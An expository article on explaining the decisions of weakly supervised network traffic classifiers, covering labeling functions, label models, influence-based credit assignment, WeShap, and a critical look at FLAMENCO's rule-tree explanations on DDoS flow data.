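# Explaining the decisions of weakly supervised network classifiers, one at a time and as a whole

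## How weakly supervised network classifiers are built, and what local and global explanations are

A network classifier sorts network traffic or measurements into categories such as attack and benign, or congestion and noise. Most learn from labeled examples. Weak supervision provides these labels without requiring anyone to check each example by hand. Operators write their rules of thumb as short programs, run the programs over unlabeled data, and train the classifier on the resulting labels, some of which are wrong. Explaining such a classifier means describing, in a way a person can follow, why it produced one output or how it behaves in general.

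A network operator sees a single flow marked as an attack. Several thousand packets, nearly all the same size, went from port 123, which time servers use, to a machine inside her company within a few seconds. This pattern fits an amplification attack, in which someone sends small requests to public servers using the victim's address, so that the much larger replies go to the victim. It also fits a badly configured monitoring tool that queries a time server far too often. The example is invented, but *FLAMENCO* (Lavinia, 2021) starts from a similar scenario, in which two company networks face distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, floods of traffic from many machines at once. Lavinia points out that operators answer for their decisions, so they want reasons before they act on a model's output. In this case, the operator wants to know why the classifier called the flow an attack.

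### The data, and why few of them have labels

Her alert is based on a flow record. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties, normally the source and destination addresses, the two ports and the transport protocol. A flow meter gathers those packets and exports one record summarizing them: the number of packets and bytes, the duration, the average packet size and sometimes the gaps between packets. The meter's settings affect these figures. On a busy network, it typically closes a record after 15 to 30 seconds without a packet, so a session with longer pauses is split into several records. If a meter samples only one packet in every N, the gaps between packets look longer than they were. A short duration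 in an explanation may therefore result from the meter's settings rather than the traffic.

The other kind of data is latency series, which are sequences of round-trip times, the milliseconds a packet needs to reach a destination and come back. Tools such as ping and traceroute collect them. These measurements are noisy. Muthukumar and Durairajan, in *Denoising Internet Delay Measurements using Weak Supervision*, describe a path that normally takes 10 ms and suddenly shows a delay close to one second. An operator who dismisses the reading may route traffic badly if packets really are waiting in a buffer, but if she believes it and it is noise, she may search packet traces for a problem that does not exist. A brief spike suggests noise and a sustained rise suggests congestion, but the field has no agreed criterion for either.

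Labels for network data are scarce, partly because so few people can supply them. Large image collections relied on paid crowds for labels, since almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat. *Challenges in Using ML for Networking Research* (Lavinia, Durairajan and colleagues, 2020) argues that crowdsourcing does not work for network data, because labeling it correctly requires knowledge of protocols, configurations and policies. Even experts lack an agreed list of features that mark, for example, the onset of a DDoS attack in flow records.

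Nearly all network data contain identifying information, so owners rarely share them. Sharing a trained model instead is also risky, because an attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Networks also differ, so a threshold that one operator found by experience may be useless elsewhere. In Lavinia's examples, round-trip times from Seattle to Los Angeles are very different from those from Seattle to Shanghai, and two companies may run firewalls from different vendors or configure the same firewall differently. Lavinia proposes that operators share the rule itself as code that each network runs on its own data, which is safer than sharing the data or a trained model.

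### From rules to a trained classifier

Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Snorkel DryBell*, set out the usual pipeline in three stages. It begins with labeling functions. A labeling function is a short program that takes one data point and either votes for a class or abstains. For the flow in the alert, an operator might have written these:

- vote "attack" if the source port is 123 and the average packet is larger than 400 bytes; otherwise abstain
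- vote "attack" if more than 1,000 packets arrive within five seconds; otherwise abstain
- vote "benign" if the destination is one of the company's own time servers; otherwise abstain

Abstaining matters because a rule of thumb usually doesn't apply to most of the traffic. Running every function on every unlabeled flow gives a table of votes, with one row per flow and one column per function.

*Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger et al., 2020) defines two properties of a labeling function that matter here. Coverage is the share of data points on which the function does not abstain. Accuracy is the probability that its vote is correct when it does not abstain. We can compute coverage from the table of votes, but measuring accuracy directly requires true labels, and weak supervision is used because those are unavailable.

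The label model, the second stage, estimates the functions' accuracies without any true labels, using how often the functions agree. Suppose that three functions, A, B and C, vote on every flow, that each is right more often than wrong and equally reliable on attacks and on benign traffic, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Functions that are usually right will often agree, because they usually both give the correct vote, while a function that guesses agrees with the others about half the time. If A and B agree on 82% of the flows, and C agrees with each of them on 74%, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A and B and 80% for C. For example, two functions that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of flows and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

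Real tables have abstentions and many more columns, so Bach and colleagues fit all the parameters at once. They choose the values that make the observed table of votes most probable. Because the true label of each data point is unknown, they sum the probabilities over both possible labels.

The label model relies heavily on the assumption that rules make unrelated mistakes, which Boecking and colleagues adopt for simplicity. If two rules both depend on packet size, they will be wrong on the same flows, and a label model that treats them as independent will count their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. More elaborate label models can represent such dependencies, but none can detect from votes alone a mistaken belief shared by every operator who wrote a rule.

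The label model uses these accuracies to weigh the votes on each flow and combine them into one probabilistic label, called the weak label, such as an 80% chance of attack. A plain majority vote is a simpler alternative. According to the survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), which of the two works better in practice depends on the number of labeling functions.

The last stage trains the end classifier, which can be anything from a decision tree to a neural network. Training accounts for the uncertainty of the weak labels. A flow labeled 80% likely to be an attack contributes 80% of the penalty the classifier would incur if the flow were an attack, plus 20% of the penalty if it were benign. Once trained, the end classifier classifies new flows without the labeling functions.

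One reason to train a classifier instead of just keeping the rules is that it can cover flows on which every rule abstains, because it picks up other features that correlate with the ones in the rules. Another is that the rules may need information that is too slow or too expensive to obtain in live use. In one case that Bach and colleagues describe, Google had 140 sources of weak labels that used offline data such as aggregate statistics and graphs of relationships. The classifier they trained received only real-time features of each event. It found 58% more events of interest than the same network trained on an unweighted combination of the sources. This is awkward for anyone who wants an explanation, because the reasons in the rules can refer to quantities that the classifier never receives.

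### From Snorkel to network data

Writing labels as programs in this way is called data programming, which Ratner and co-workers proposed in 2016. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned it into a general system. In its user study, which did not involve network traffic, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labeling, and predictive performance was on average 45.5% higher than after seven hours of hand labeling.

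Muthukumar and Durairajan applied the method to latency data in 2019 with NoMoNoise, a system that separates good readings from noisy ones. Their labeling functions ranged from fixed rules (a reading above 100 ms between two given endpoints is noise) to statistical thresholds and clustering methods. The thresholds from ten common techniques differed more than threefold for one address and more than fourfold for another. NoMoNoise used Snorkel to learn from such disagreements and a small number of hand-labeled readings, then trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order. The system was scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of readings marked good that are good) with recall (the share of good readings that the model finds) and has a maximum of 1. On pings from a laboratory network, the score for a rule that uses the plain average as its threshold rose from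 0.63 to 0.86, while the score for k-means clustering fell from 0.98 to 0.97. The hand-labeled test set held only 100 readings from one address.

A year later, Lavinia and colleagues presented EMERGE, which automated much of the rule writing. It fits many small classifiers to combinations of statistics such as the mean, maximum and variance, then uses them instead of handwritten rules to label the data. In a test on 75,359 round-trip times from 28 pairs of endpoints, the LSTM trained on these labels reached an average F1 of 0.996, compared with 0.972 for the best simple labeling method.

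The researchers labelled the test data using a threshold they set for each pair after inspecting the data. To balance the two classes, they also generated extra noisy readings at random above that threshold before splitting the data into training and test sets. The 0.996 therefore measures how closely the LSTM reproduces their threshold. The experiment does not test whether the threshold itself separates noise from real delay.

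A second experiment by the same team is more informative about rules. Two outlier detectors gave an F1 of 0.890. Adding the plain average as a third labeling function lowered the score to 0.733, and adding the average plus two standard deviations as a fourth raised it to 0.914. A bad rule can do real damage, and the effect of any one rule depends on which other rules are used with it.

Neither system has become the normal way to label traffic. In their 2026 tutorial, Pekár and colleagues list five main methods: inspecting packet contents, generating traffic from known sources in a laboratory, checking port numbers, probing the remote server, and looking up addresses in threat-intelligence lists. They don't list labeling functions, although they suggest combining methods through voting schemes, which resembles a label model. *From Flows to Words* (2025) likewise describes the dominant practice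 in intrusion detection as extracting features from flow records and training on labeled data.

Alternatives to handwritten rules have also improved. The method in *Network Traffic Classification Using Self-Supervised Learning and Confident Learning* (2025) starts from a small labeled seed, assigns provisional labels to the remaining flows and filters out the doubtful ones. It reached 96.29% accuracy, compared with 91.64% for ET-BERT, a pretrained model given the same small labeled set. Lang (2025) notes in *Learning from Weak Supervision* that weak supervision is now widespread outside networking, often with automated models in place of human annotators. But little research combines operators' rules, a label model and a network classifier, and few people have studied how to explain the result. Much of the relevant evidence therefore has to come from network classifiers trained on other kinds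 of labels.

### Three questions inside "why was this called an attack?"

The operator who asks about the flow from port 123 could be asking about the rules, the classifier or the network, and a good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

If she is asking about the rules, she wants to know why traffic like this was labeled "attack" in the training data. The labeling functions and the label model determined that label. Perhaps the port rule and the packet-count rule both voted "attack" on similar flows, and the time-server rule abstained.

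The port rule that explains a flow's label may not explain why the trained classifier gave its output for that flow. Suppose the engineers removed port numbers from the inputs so that the classifier would not rely on them. The port rule still shaped the training labels, but the classifier cannot have used the port. It must have relied on something that correlated with port 123 in the training data, perhaps the uniform packet size.

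Neither the votes nor the model's internals show whether the network was attacked. To find out, the operator may have to call whoever runs the monitoring tool.

An audit of 14 benchmark entries for encrypted traffic by Huang and Yang (2026), in *SoK*, shows how inaccurate labels can be. In six of the entries, the builders had copied the label of a whole capture session or application run onto every flow inside it, including flows for which they had no separate evidence. Flows with identical features then get different labels, and no classifier that receives only those features can get all of them right. For the public benchmarks built this way, Huang and Yang computed an upper limit on balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the dataset. They also relabeled 73,373 sessions of one benchmark using evidence from each connection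 separately. Without any change to the traffic, this reduced a measure of conflict between the labels of identical-looking flows from 0.4197 to 0.0169.

These benchmarks did not use labeling functions, but "everything from this machine during the attack is attack traffic" is the sort of rule an operator would write as a labeling function, and it would cause the same kind of error.

### Local and global explanations

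A local explanation describes why the end classifier gave one output. For the alert, it might show that the packet count and the uniform packet size pushed the output towards "attack" and that the short duration pushed it the other way. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce local explanations by crediting an output to individual input features. A global explanation describes how the end classifier behaves over all the inputs it is meant for. Trustee, for example, fits one decision tree to imitate the whole model. A local explanation of the alert may not apply to the next flow from port 123, while a global explanation can describe most traffic well and still be wrong about the unusual flow that set off the alert. Both kinds explain the classifier rather than the labeling functions, and neither can establish on its own that an attack took place.

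The word "local" has a second, confusing use in networking papers. Some classifiers do several jobs, such as removing noise from a latency series and then detecting congestion in it, and some authors also call an explanation of one of those jobs "local". *ARISE* cites LIME and SHAP as local methods, meaning that they explain single decisions, but its own system offers reasoning at the level of sub-tasks. Knowing that the congestion part of a model raised an alarm narrows the search for the cause, but doesn't show which readings triggered it. From here on, "local explanation" means an explanation of one decision, and "sub-task explanation" means an explanation of one component task.

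An explanation can also misrepresent the classifier, or match the classifier and still be wrong about the network. Many methods rely on a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the end classifier, either near one data point or everywhere. Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the classifier, while correctness is whether that output matches what happened on the network. For example, a decision tree might agree with the classifier on 99 of every 100 flows. If the classifier learned from a bad rule to call every large backup an attack, the tree will mislabel nearly all of them too, despite its high fidelity.

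Huang and Yang found that identifying fields such as hardware addresses sometimes remain in published datasets, and that a simple lookup on such a field can then recover most of the label information it holds. Such a field is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on hardware addresses would rank the address first, and an engineer who saw this would know not to trust the model on another network.

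The opposite failure is harder to notice. An explanation may name port 123 and large packets, as the operator expected, when the classifier in fact used something else. If she judges the explanation by how well it fits her own knowledge of attacks, she will not detect the error. Lavinia and colleagues warned in 2020 that many explanations of black-box models are unreliable or misleading.

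## Tracing a decision back to the labeling functions

Labeling functions are programs, so an operator who wants to know why traffic like hers counts as an attack can run them again. She takes these steps:

1. Run every labeling function on the flow in the alert and write down each vote and each abstention.
2. Read the accuracy that the label model estimated for each function that voted, and the share of attacks it assumed.
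3. Compute the label that the flow would have received in training.
4. Find the training flows that most influenced the classifier's decision, and list the functions that labeled them.

The first three steps are quick, but the flow in the alert is new, so the classifier never learned from the label they produce. Only the fourth step finds labels used to train the classifier. The operator also has to run the functions as they were during training, because a function that looks up addresses in a threat list, for example, may vote differently with today's list.

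### Computing the label from two votes

Suppose the flow came from source port 5555 and its packets average 80 bytes. Two rules vote on it and the others abstain. The port rule votes "attack" because the source port is at most 6600, and its estimated accuracy is 0.9. The size rule votes "benign" because the average packet is smaller than 100 bytes, and its estimated accuracy is 0.6. Both accuracies are illustrative.

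As in the earlier example with rules A, B and C, we assume that the rules make unrelated mistakes and are equally reliable on both classes. We also assume that attacks and benign flows are equally common and that an abstention is not evidence for either class. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) makes the last assumption in its label model, where each rule's chance of abstaining does not depend on the true class.

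If the flow is an attack, the port rule is right and the size rule is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it is benign, the port rule is wrong and the size rule is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Therefore:

P(attack) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 0.857

If the size rule's accuracy were 0.95 instead, the probability of an attack would be 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32. The label would then favor "benign" even though the votes are the same, so a list of votes without accuracies doesn't explain a label. The probability also depends on the assumed share of attacks. With the original accuracies but attacks making up 1% of traffic, it is 0.057.

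The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. A vote from a rule with accuracy 0.9 multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and an opposing vote from a rule with accuracy 0.6 divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which leaves odds of 6 to 1. One rule with accuracy 0.9 outweighs five independent opposing rules with accuracy 0.6, but six of them would outweigh it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted sum of votes, which is the form *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) uses for its label model.

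A plain majority vote ignores these weights and would produce a tie for this flow. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) points out that majority voting can give arbitrarily bad results when one accurate rule is combined with many whose votes are random. Majority voting is often good enough, though, and Ratner and colleagues added a check to Snorkel that estimates whether weighting could correct enough labels to be worth the time. On one of their datasets, the check correctly chose the majority vote, which made each run 1.8 times faster. The operator therefore needs to know which method produced her labels.

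### Where the accuracies come from

An operator can estimate the accuracies by checking some votes by hand. The search system's engineers did this with a small labeled set that took their annotators a few hours. These estimates have sampling error. If an operator checks 100 of the size rule's votes and finds 60 correct, the 95% margin of error is about 0.10 either way. Because of this uncertainty alone, the label for the flow could be anywhere between about 0.79 and 0.90.

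The alternative is the inference from agreement described earlier, for which *Train and You'll Miss It* gives a formula. Count "attack" as +1 and "benign" as −1, and let E(A,B) be the average product of the votes of rules A and B, which is +1 if they always agree and −1 if they never do. For three independent rules that are better than chance:

a(A) = √( E(A,B) × E(A,C) / E(B,C) ), and accuracy of A = (a(A) + 1) / 2

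The formula needs three rules because the agreement rate between two rules doesn't determine their accuracies, however much unlabeled traffic is available. If the port rule and the size rule were the only ones, and could each vote both ways, their accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 would make them agree on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of flows. Two rules with accuracies of 0.7 would also agree on 58% of flows, but the label for this flow would then be 0.5 instead of 0.857.

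### Rules that copy each other

Suppose a colleague adds a copy of the size rule under another name, and the operator applies the formula to all three rules. The size rule and its copy agree on every flow, so E is 1 for that pair, while E is 0.16 between either of them and the port rule. The formula then puts the size rule's accuracy at 100% and the port rule's at 58%, barely better than guessing, even though the port rule is the better one. As a result, the flow is labeled benign with certainty.

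Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but partial copies are common in flow records because the features depend on one another. For example, the average packet size is the number of bytes divided by the number of packets.

In *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018), the user states which rules depend on each other, and the method estimates the rules' accuracies from the pairs with no direct dependence. Three independent rules give three pairs, enough to determine the three unknown accuracies. If two of the rules are related, only two usable pairs remain, which is too few. The paper includes a test that warns users when this happens, and the remedy is to add more rules. In simulations, the method recovered the accuracies even with many related pairs, whereas a model that assumed independence failed.

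Even when the list of dependencies is correct, how often the rules agree does not fully determine their accuracies. Replacing every accuracy with 1 minus that accuracy, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, leaves the agreement rates unchanged. The label model therefore depends on the assumption that the rules are better than chance on average, and an operator who reads accuracies from it accepts that assumption too.

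### Rules that can vote for only one class

An operator would normally write the port rule to vote "attack" or abstain, but never to vote "benign". All three rules for the port 123 alert had this form, and Ratner, Hancock and colleagues report that users write such one-sided rules more often than any other kind.

Agreement between one-sided rules tells us nothing about their accuracy. Two attack-only rules agree on every flow where both vote, however bad they are, so the formula would give three such rules perfect accuracy. An attack-only rule and a benign-only rule always disagree when both vote. If the port rule and the size rule could each vote only one way, their agreement would be either 0% or 100%, not the 58% above.

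Abstention is also evidence. Suppose an attack-only rule votes on 45% of attacks and 5% of benign flows. When it votes, the odds of an attack rise ninefold. When it abstains, they fall by about two fifths, because it abstains on 55% of attacks and 95% of benign flows. A trace that lists only votes would omit the evidence from abstentions.

The accuracy of such a rule depends on how common attacks are. If half of the flows are attacks, 90% of the rule's votes are correct. If 1% are attacks, only about 8% are correct, even though the rule itself has not changed. An accuracy measured on a laboratory dataset with many attacks can therefore be badly wrong for a company network.

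Ratner, Hancock and colleagues handle one-sided rules by fitting a separate accuracy for each output a rule can give, counting abstention as an output. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points on three text-classification tasks, but they did not test it on network rules. Port and threshold rules often vote only one way, so an operator should check whether her label model does something similar before trusting the accuracies in a trace.

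### Passing credit through training

The fourth step of the trace requires a link between the decision and particular training labels. The direct way to find one is to delete a vote, train the classifier again and see whether its output changes, but this is too slow for millions of votes. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. For a decision z and a training flow i, the formula is:

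influence of i on z = −g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the penalty for a wrong output changes with each parameter of the classifier. H is the Hessian of the total training loss, which describes how the gradient of that loss changes. The score estimates how much the loss on z would rise if flow i counted slightly more in training. A positive score means flow i pushes the classifier away from the label chosen for z, and a negative score means it supports that label.

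An ordinary influence function stops at the training flow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function*, go one step further and divide the flow's influence among the rules that labeled it. They start from label models in which each vote adds a certain weight to each class, and the weak label is the class's share of the total weight. Because the label is a sum over rules, the training loss is one too. The part that belongs to flow i, rule j and class c is:

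loss(i, j, c) = −[ W(i, j, c) / S(i) ] × log f(i, c)

W(i, j, c) is the weight that rule j's output gives to class c on flow i, S(i) is the total weight on that flow, and f(i, c) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class. The influence of each part is then:

φ(i, j, c) = −g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(i, j, c)

where ∇ again means the gradient. Adding the scores over classes gives the influence of one vote. Adding them over all flows as well gives the influence of a rule.

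If a training flow had the same two votes as the example, a majority vote would label it half attack and half benign. The port rule and the size rule would each account for half of the weight in its loss. The operator doesn't know the true class of the flow in her alert, but she can compute the scores for the label "attack" and look for the most negative ones, which correspond to the votes that did most to produce the alert.

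The division is exact only for label models that add weights in this way. Statistical label models such as Snorkel's multiply probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with an additive model fitted to give nearly the same labels. The scores then describe training on the additive model's labels.

### How well source-aware influence works

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets of text, images and tables. None contained flow records or latency series. The closest was a table of website features for detecting phishing, and its rules came from a decision tree trained on correct labels, not from an operator's experience. The main experiments used logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs.

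The classifier once mistook a photograph of a dog for a golf club. Under two different label models, the same mislabeled training image had the most influence on this mistake, but the most influential labeling function was trained on paintings under one label model and on clip art under the other. An engineer who knew only the training image could not have seen this difference.

Another test used the scores to find incorrect votes. The measure was average precision, which is 1 if every incorrect vote ranks above every correct one. With the Snorkel label model, one version of the method averaged 0.760, compared with 0.640 for a simple nearest-neighbor check that used the same hand-labeled data. On the phishing data, the method reached 0.889 and the check reached 0.822. The check did better on a mushroom dataset, with 0.975 against the method's 0.897.

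Besides finding incorrect votes, an explanation should predict what would happen if a rule were absent. Zhang and colleagues removed each rule's part of the loss, retrained the classifier and compared the real effects with the estimated ones. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match, ranged from 0.675 to 0.766 across three label models. On the phishing data, the correlation was at least 0.907 for all three. Two correlations were strongly negative, −0.700 and −0.600, but each came from a dataset with only five rules, where a few exchanged positions can reverse the correlation. This is decent evidence about whole rules, but the researchers did not run the same retraining test for single votes or single decisions, which the operator would rely on.

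The theory also assumes that training reached a well-defined minimum of the loss, which is not the case for neural networks. When a small two-layer network replaced logistic regression, the scores still found incorrect votes better on average than the simple check (0.710 against 0.640 with the Snorkel label model). Zhang and colleagues did not test larger networks, so their results are weak evidence of how well the scores would work for an LSTM trained on latency series.

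### WeShap: exact credit in a simpler pipeline

In *WeShap*, Guan and Koudas (2024) avoid the approximation by replacing the label model with a majority vote and the end classifier with a nearest-neighbor model, which averages the labels of the K most similar training points. In this simpler pipeline, they can calculate each rule's Shapley value exactly. A Shapley value is a rule's average contribution over every order in which the rules could be added.

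For two classes, the calculation for one training point begins with what a correct vote adds when a correct votes and b incorrect votes are already present:

ψ(a, b) = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1) − a / (a + b), or 0.5 if there are no earlier votes

Suppose the port rule votes "attack" on a training flow and the size rule votes "benign". The port rule raises the probability of attack from 0.5 to 1 if it comes first, and from 0 to 0.5 if it comes after the size rule. Its average contribution to the label "attack" is therefore 0.5, and the size rule's is −0.5.

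The value of rule j for a new point x with label y is the average of these contributions over the point's nearest neighbors:

WeShap(j; x, y) = (1/K) × Σ contribution of rule j to label y on each neighbor

Suppose the alert has three nearest neighbors in the training data. Both rules voted on two of them, and only the port rule voted on the third. The port rule's value is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5, and the size rule's is (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0) / 3 = −0.33. The values add up to 0.17, which is the difference between the simpler pipeline's output of 0.67 and the starting point of 0.5. The estimated accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 don't affect this result because a majority vote doesn't use them.

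Guan and Koudas tested WeShap on nine datasets of text, tables and images, none of which contained network traffic. Each dataset had between 56 and 296 rules. They ranked the rules by value, added them in that order and measured the accuracy of a real pipeline after each addition. With Snorkel as the label model, the average accuracy was 0.768 for WeShap, 0.732 for source-aware influence and 0.721 for a random order. A simpler ranking from Boecking and colleagues, which multiplies a rule's coverage by its advantage over chance, gave 0.725. With majority voting instead of Snorkel, WeShap's lead over source-aware influence was smaller, at 0.803 against 0.798.

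Accuracy alone can misrank a rule because it does not show which examples the rule gets wrong. In a task of detecting animals in photographs, a rule that voted "no animal" for any outdoor scene was right 66% of the time, yet its WeShap value was negative. When Guan and Koudas traced individual mistakes on this dataset, they found that most came from rules that voted "no animal". Removing harmful votes raised average accuracy across the nine datasets from 0.734 to 0.846, but this is a repair and needs separate checks.

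WeShap took seconds to run, while source-aware influence took 356 times as long on average. However, WeShap explains the simpler pipeline, so its values apply to the real classifier only to the extent that the two behave alike. WeShap's values worked best on datasets where similar points had the same label. On a question-classification dataset where this was less true, its ranking was no better than a random order.

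That could be a serious problem for flow records. Ports 5555 and 5556 are numerically close but may serve unrelated programs, while ports 80 and 8080 are far apart but often both carry web traffic. Using WeShap on flows requires a distance measure that handles this, and neither paper provides evidence on which one would work. Both methods also need some correctly labeled flows to test their performance, although weak supervision was meant to make such labels unnecessary.

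### From the label to the classifier's output

The operator can now say which rules vote on her flow, how the label model weights them and, with some uncertainty, which past votes made the classifier more likely to predict "attack". She still doesn't know what the classifier computes from the flow.

Suppose she lowers the port rule's limit from 6600 to 5000. The rule now abstains on port 5555, and the flow's label drops from 0.857 to 0.4 because only the size rule still votes. The classifier doesn't run the rules, so it will keep classifying the flow as an attack until someone retrains it.

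Even a retrained classifier can disagree with the label model that labeled its training data. When Ratner, Hancock and colleagues used the label model itself to classify names in news text, it was 75.2% accurate, while the classifier trained on its labels reached 82.2%. The two must have given different outputs on at least 7% of the examples. The gains on their other two tasks, which had far less training data, were only 2.1 and 1.0 percentage points. Where the outputs differ, the labeling functions' votes cannot explain the classifier's answer, even if the trace is perfect.

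Source-aware influence and WeShap assign credit to votes and rules, not to features of the new flow. To find out which features the classifier relied on, the operator has to examine how its output depends on them.

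## Testing whether the labeling functions explain the trained classifier

An operator might hope to avoid the work of that examination. Her rules produced the labels that the classifier learned from, and Zhang and colleagues write that such labels directly determine how it behaves. If so, the rules might be enough to explain its behavior.

Lavinia built FLAMENCO partly on this idea at the University of Oregon in 2021. The system draws the labeling functions as a tree, and an operator follows a flow down the branches to "explain" the output of a separately trained LSTM. Lavinia also compared the tree's outputs with the LSTM's, so we can check how well the idea works on flow records.

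### How FLAMENCO turns rules into a tree

A FLAMENCO user either writes labeling functions by hand or lets the system generate them from a small labeled set. For handwritten functions, Snorkel is the label model, and the LSTM trains on the labels Snorkel produces.

The tree is built separately, and each node contains one rule's test, such as "source port at most 6600". A flow that passes the test receives the class the rule votes for, and a flow that fails moves down to the next rule. A flow that fails every test is labeled "inconclusive". The top rule is the one whose feature has the highest importance, a score for how much the feature helps separate the classes across the whole dataset. For one dataset, Lavinia computed these scores with the correct labels.

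The tree's tests and their order do not come from the LSTM, so replacing the LSTM with a broken one would not change the tree.

Lavinia anticipates the objection that such a tree only shows operators what they already wrote. It replies that someone who writes two rules may not know which feature matters more, and that two groups who share rules can each see how the rules apply to their own data. Both points are reasonable, but they are about the rules and the data, not the LSTM.

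For latency series, the tree shrinks to one test. In an experiment on 466,061 traceroute readings from 25 pairs of endpoints, each pair's tree labels a reading as noise if its round-trip time exceeds a threshold. LSTMs trained on FLAMENCO's labels averaged an F1 above 0.9, while those trained on labels from four standard outlier detectors stayed below 0.5. Lavinia did not compare the one-test trees with the LSTMs, so these scores reflect the quality of the labels but don't show how well the trees explain the LSTMs.

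### The order of the rules can decide the answer

For the flow from source port 5555 with packets averaging 80 bytes, the port rule votes "attack" and the size rule votes "benign". The tree calls the flow an attack if the port rule is at the top, and benign if the size rule is. Changing the order therefore gives the operator the opposite answer and a different reason, although the flow, the rules and the classifier are the same.

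Lavinia illustrates the effect with port 8888 instead, but the effect does not occur there. The port rule abstains on 8888, so both orders lead to "benign", and the text wrongly calls one of them inconclusive.

A label model weighs the two votes, while the tree stops at the first rule that votes. In the earlier calculation for this flow, a more accurate size rule changed the label from "attack" to "benign", but a tree with the port rule at the top would output "attack" either way. The tree can therefore get the training label wrong, regardless of what the classifier learned from that label.

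The order is harmless only if no two rules cast opposing votes on the same flow. The rules "attack if the source port is at most 6600" and "benign if it is at least 9000" never do, and this pair gave FLAMENCO its best result on flow records.

### A close match on synthetic traffic

Lavinia tested that pair on the NTP amplification traffic in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's synthetic *DDoS evaluation dataset (CIC-DDoS2019)*. Cleaning left 228,340 of the file's 1,217,007 flow records. On the test flows, the combined rules had an F1 of 0.899, the LSTM 0.897 and the tree 0.894.

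Two models can have similar F1 scores and still disagree about many flows, so Lavinia also counted the flows on which their outputs differed. On a fifth of the test set, the LSTM and the tree differed on 0.36% of flows, or about 33 out of 9,100.

This is a good match, but the percentage makes it look better than it is because benign flows are rare in this dataset. *A Survey for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) reports 1,202,642 NTP attack flows, which leaves at most 14,365 benign ones in the file. Even if the cleaning removed none of these, they would make up only 6.3% of the remaining flows, or about 575 of those in the comparison. If all 33 disagreements were on benign flows, the tree would disagree with the LSTM on about 6% of them. If only 1% of the flows left after cleaning were benign, that share would be more than a third.

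What the F1 scores mean also depends on which class is treated as positive. If it is "attack", a model that labels every flow an attack would score at least 0.967, better than all three. If it is "benign", the same model would score 0, and 0.897 is a strong result. Lavinia does not specify the positive class for this experiment, but it uses "benign" in the other experiment on flow records, and that choice would better explain some of the lower scores here.

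Even perfect agreement would not show that the LSTM relies on the port. Source port and average packet size have a correlation of −0.477 in these data, so an LSTM that received both features could give many of the same answers by using packet size.

### A tree that scores higher than the classifier

Another pair of rules produced a very different result. One votes "benign" if the average packet is smaller than 100 bytes. The other votes "attack" if the shortest gap between packets is below the dataset's mean of about 3,060. Three quarters of the flows have a shortest gap of 1 or less, so this rule votes "attack" on most of the data. The combined rules had an F1 of 0, compared with 0.249 for the LSTM and 0.749 for the tree.

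The order of the rules may explain this. Many flows with small packets probably receive both votes. If the label model always gave more weight to the gap rule, no flow would be labeled benign, and F1 would be 0 with "benign" as the positive class. A tree with the size rule at the top would still classify these flows as benign. Lavinia attributes the zero to a lack of true positives, which is consistent with this explanation.

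The tree's higher score is a flaw if the tree is meant to explain the LSTM, because a faithful explanation would reproduce the LSTM's mistakes. Lavinia compared individual outputs only where the F1 scores were close, and so skipped this pair, where the comparison would have been most useful.

All these figures are approximate, because FLAMENCO's tables, captions and text disagree. The tree's F1 for this last pair is 0.749 in a table and 0.728 in a caption. For the port rule combined with the size rule, the rules' F1 is 0.893 in one table and 0 in another, and the tree's is either 0.783 or 0.897.

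### A classifier that may give only one answer

The other flow dataset, Worf, contains real traffic from Front Range GigaPop, an exchange that connects universities and research laboratories in the United States. Lavinia sampled 300,000 flows, half of them attacks. The attack traffic came from three NTP attacks in 2020, and the benign traffic from five minutes on another day. The correct labels came from matching each flow's start time with the network's alert report. If start time was the only criterion, ordinary flows that began during an attack were also labeled as attacks.

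In this experiment, F1 measures how well a model finds benign traffic. Six of the seven rules can vote only "benign" or abstain. The pairs of rules gave these results:

| Pair of rules | F1, rules | F1, LSTM | F1, tree | LSTM and tree differ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| benign if at most 380 bytes; benign if at most 537,300 bytes | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.712 | 28.55% |
| attack if source port is 123; benign if at most 537,300 bytes | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.592 | 45.33% |
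| benign if at most 626 packets; benign if source port is at least 47,103 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 11.64% |
| benign if at most 190 bytes; benign if at most 100 packets | 0.516 | 0.667 | 0.707 | not measured |

All four LSTMs scored exactly 0.667, although they learned from different rules. Lavinia suggests that the rules in each pair cover much the same flows. A simpler possibility is that the LSTMs called every flow benign. Half of those answers would be correct, so precision would be 0.5, and the model would find every benign flow, so recall would be 1:

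F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

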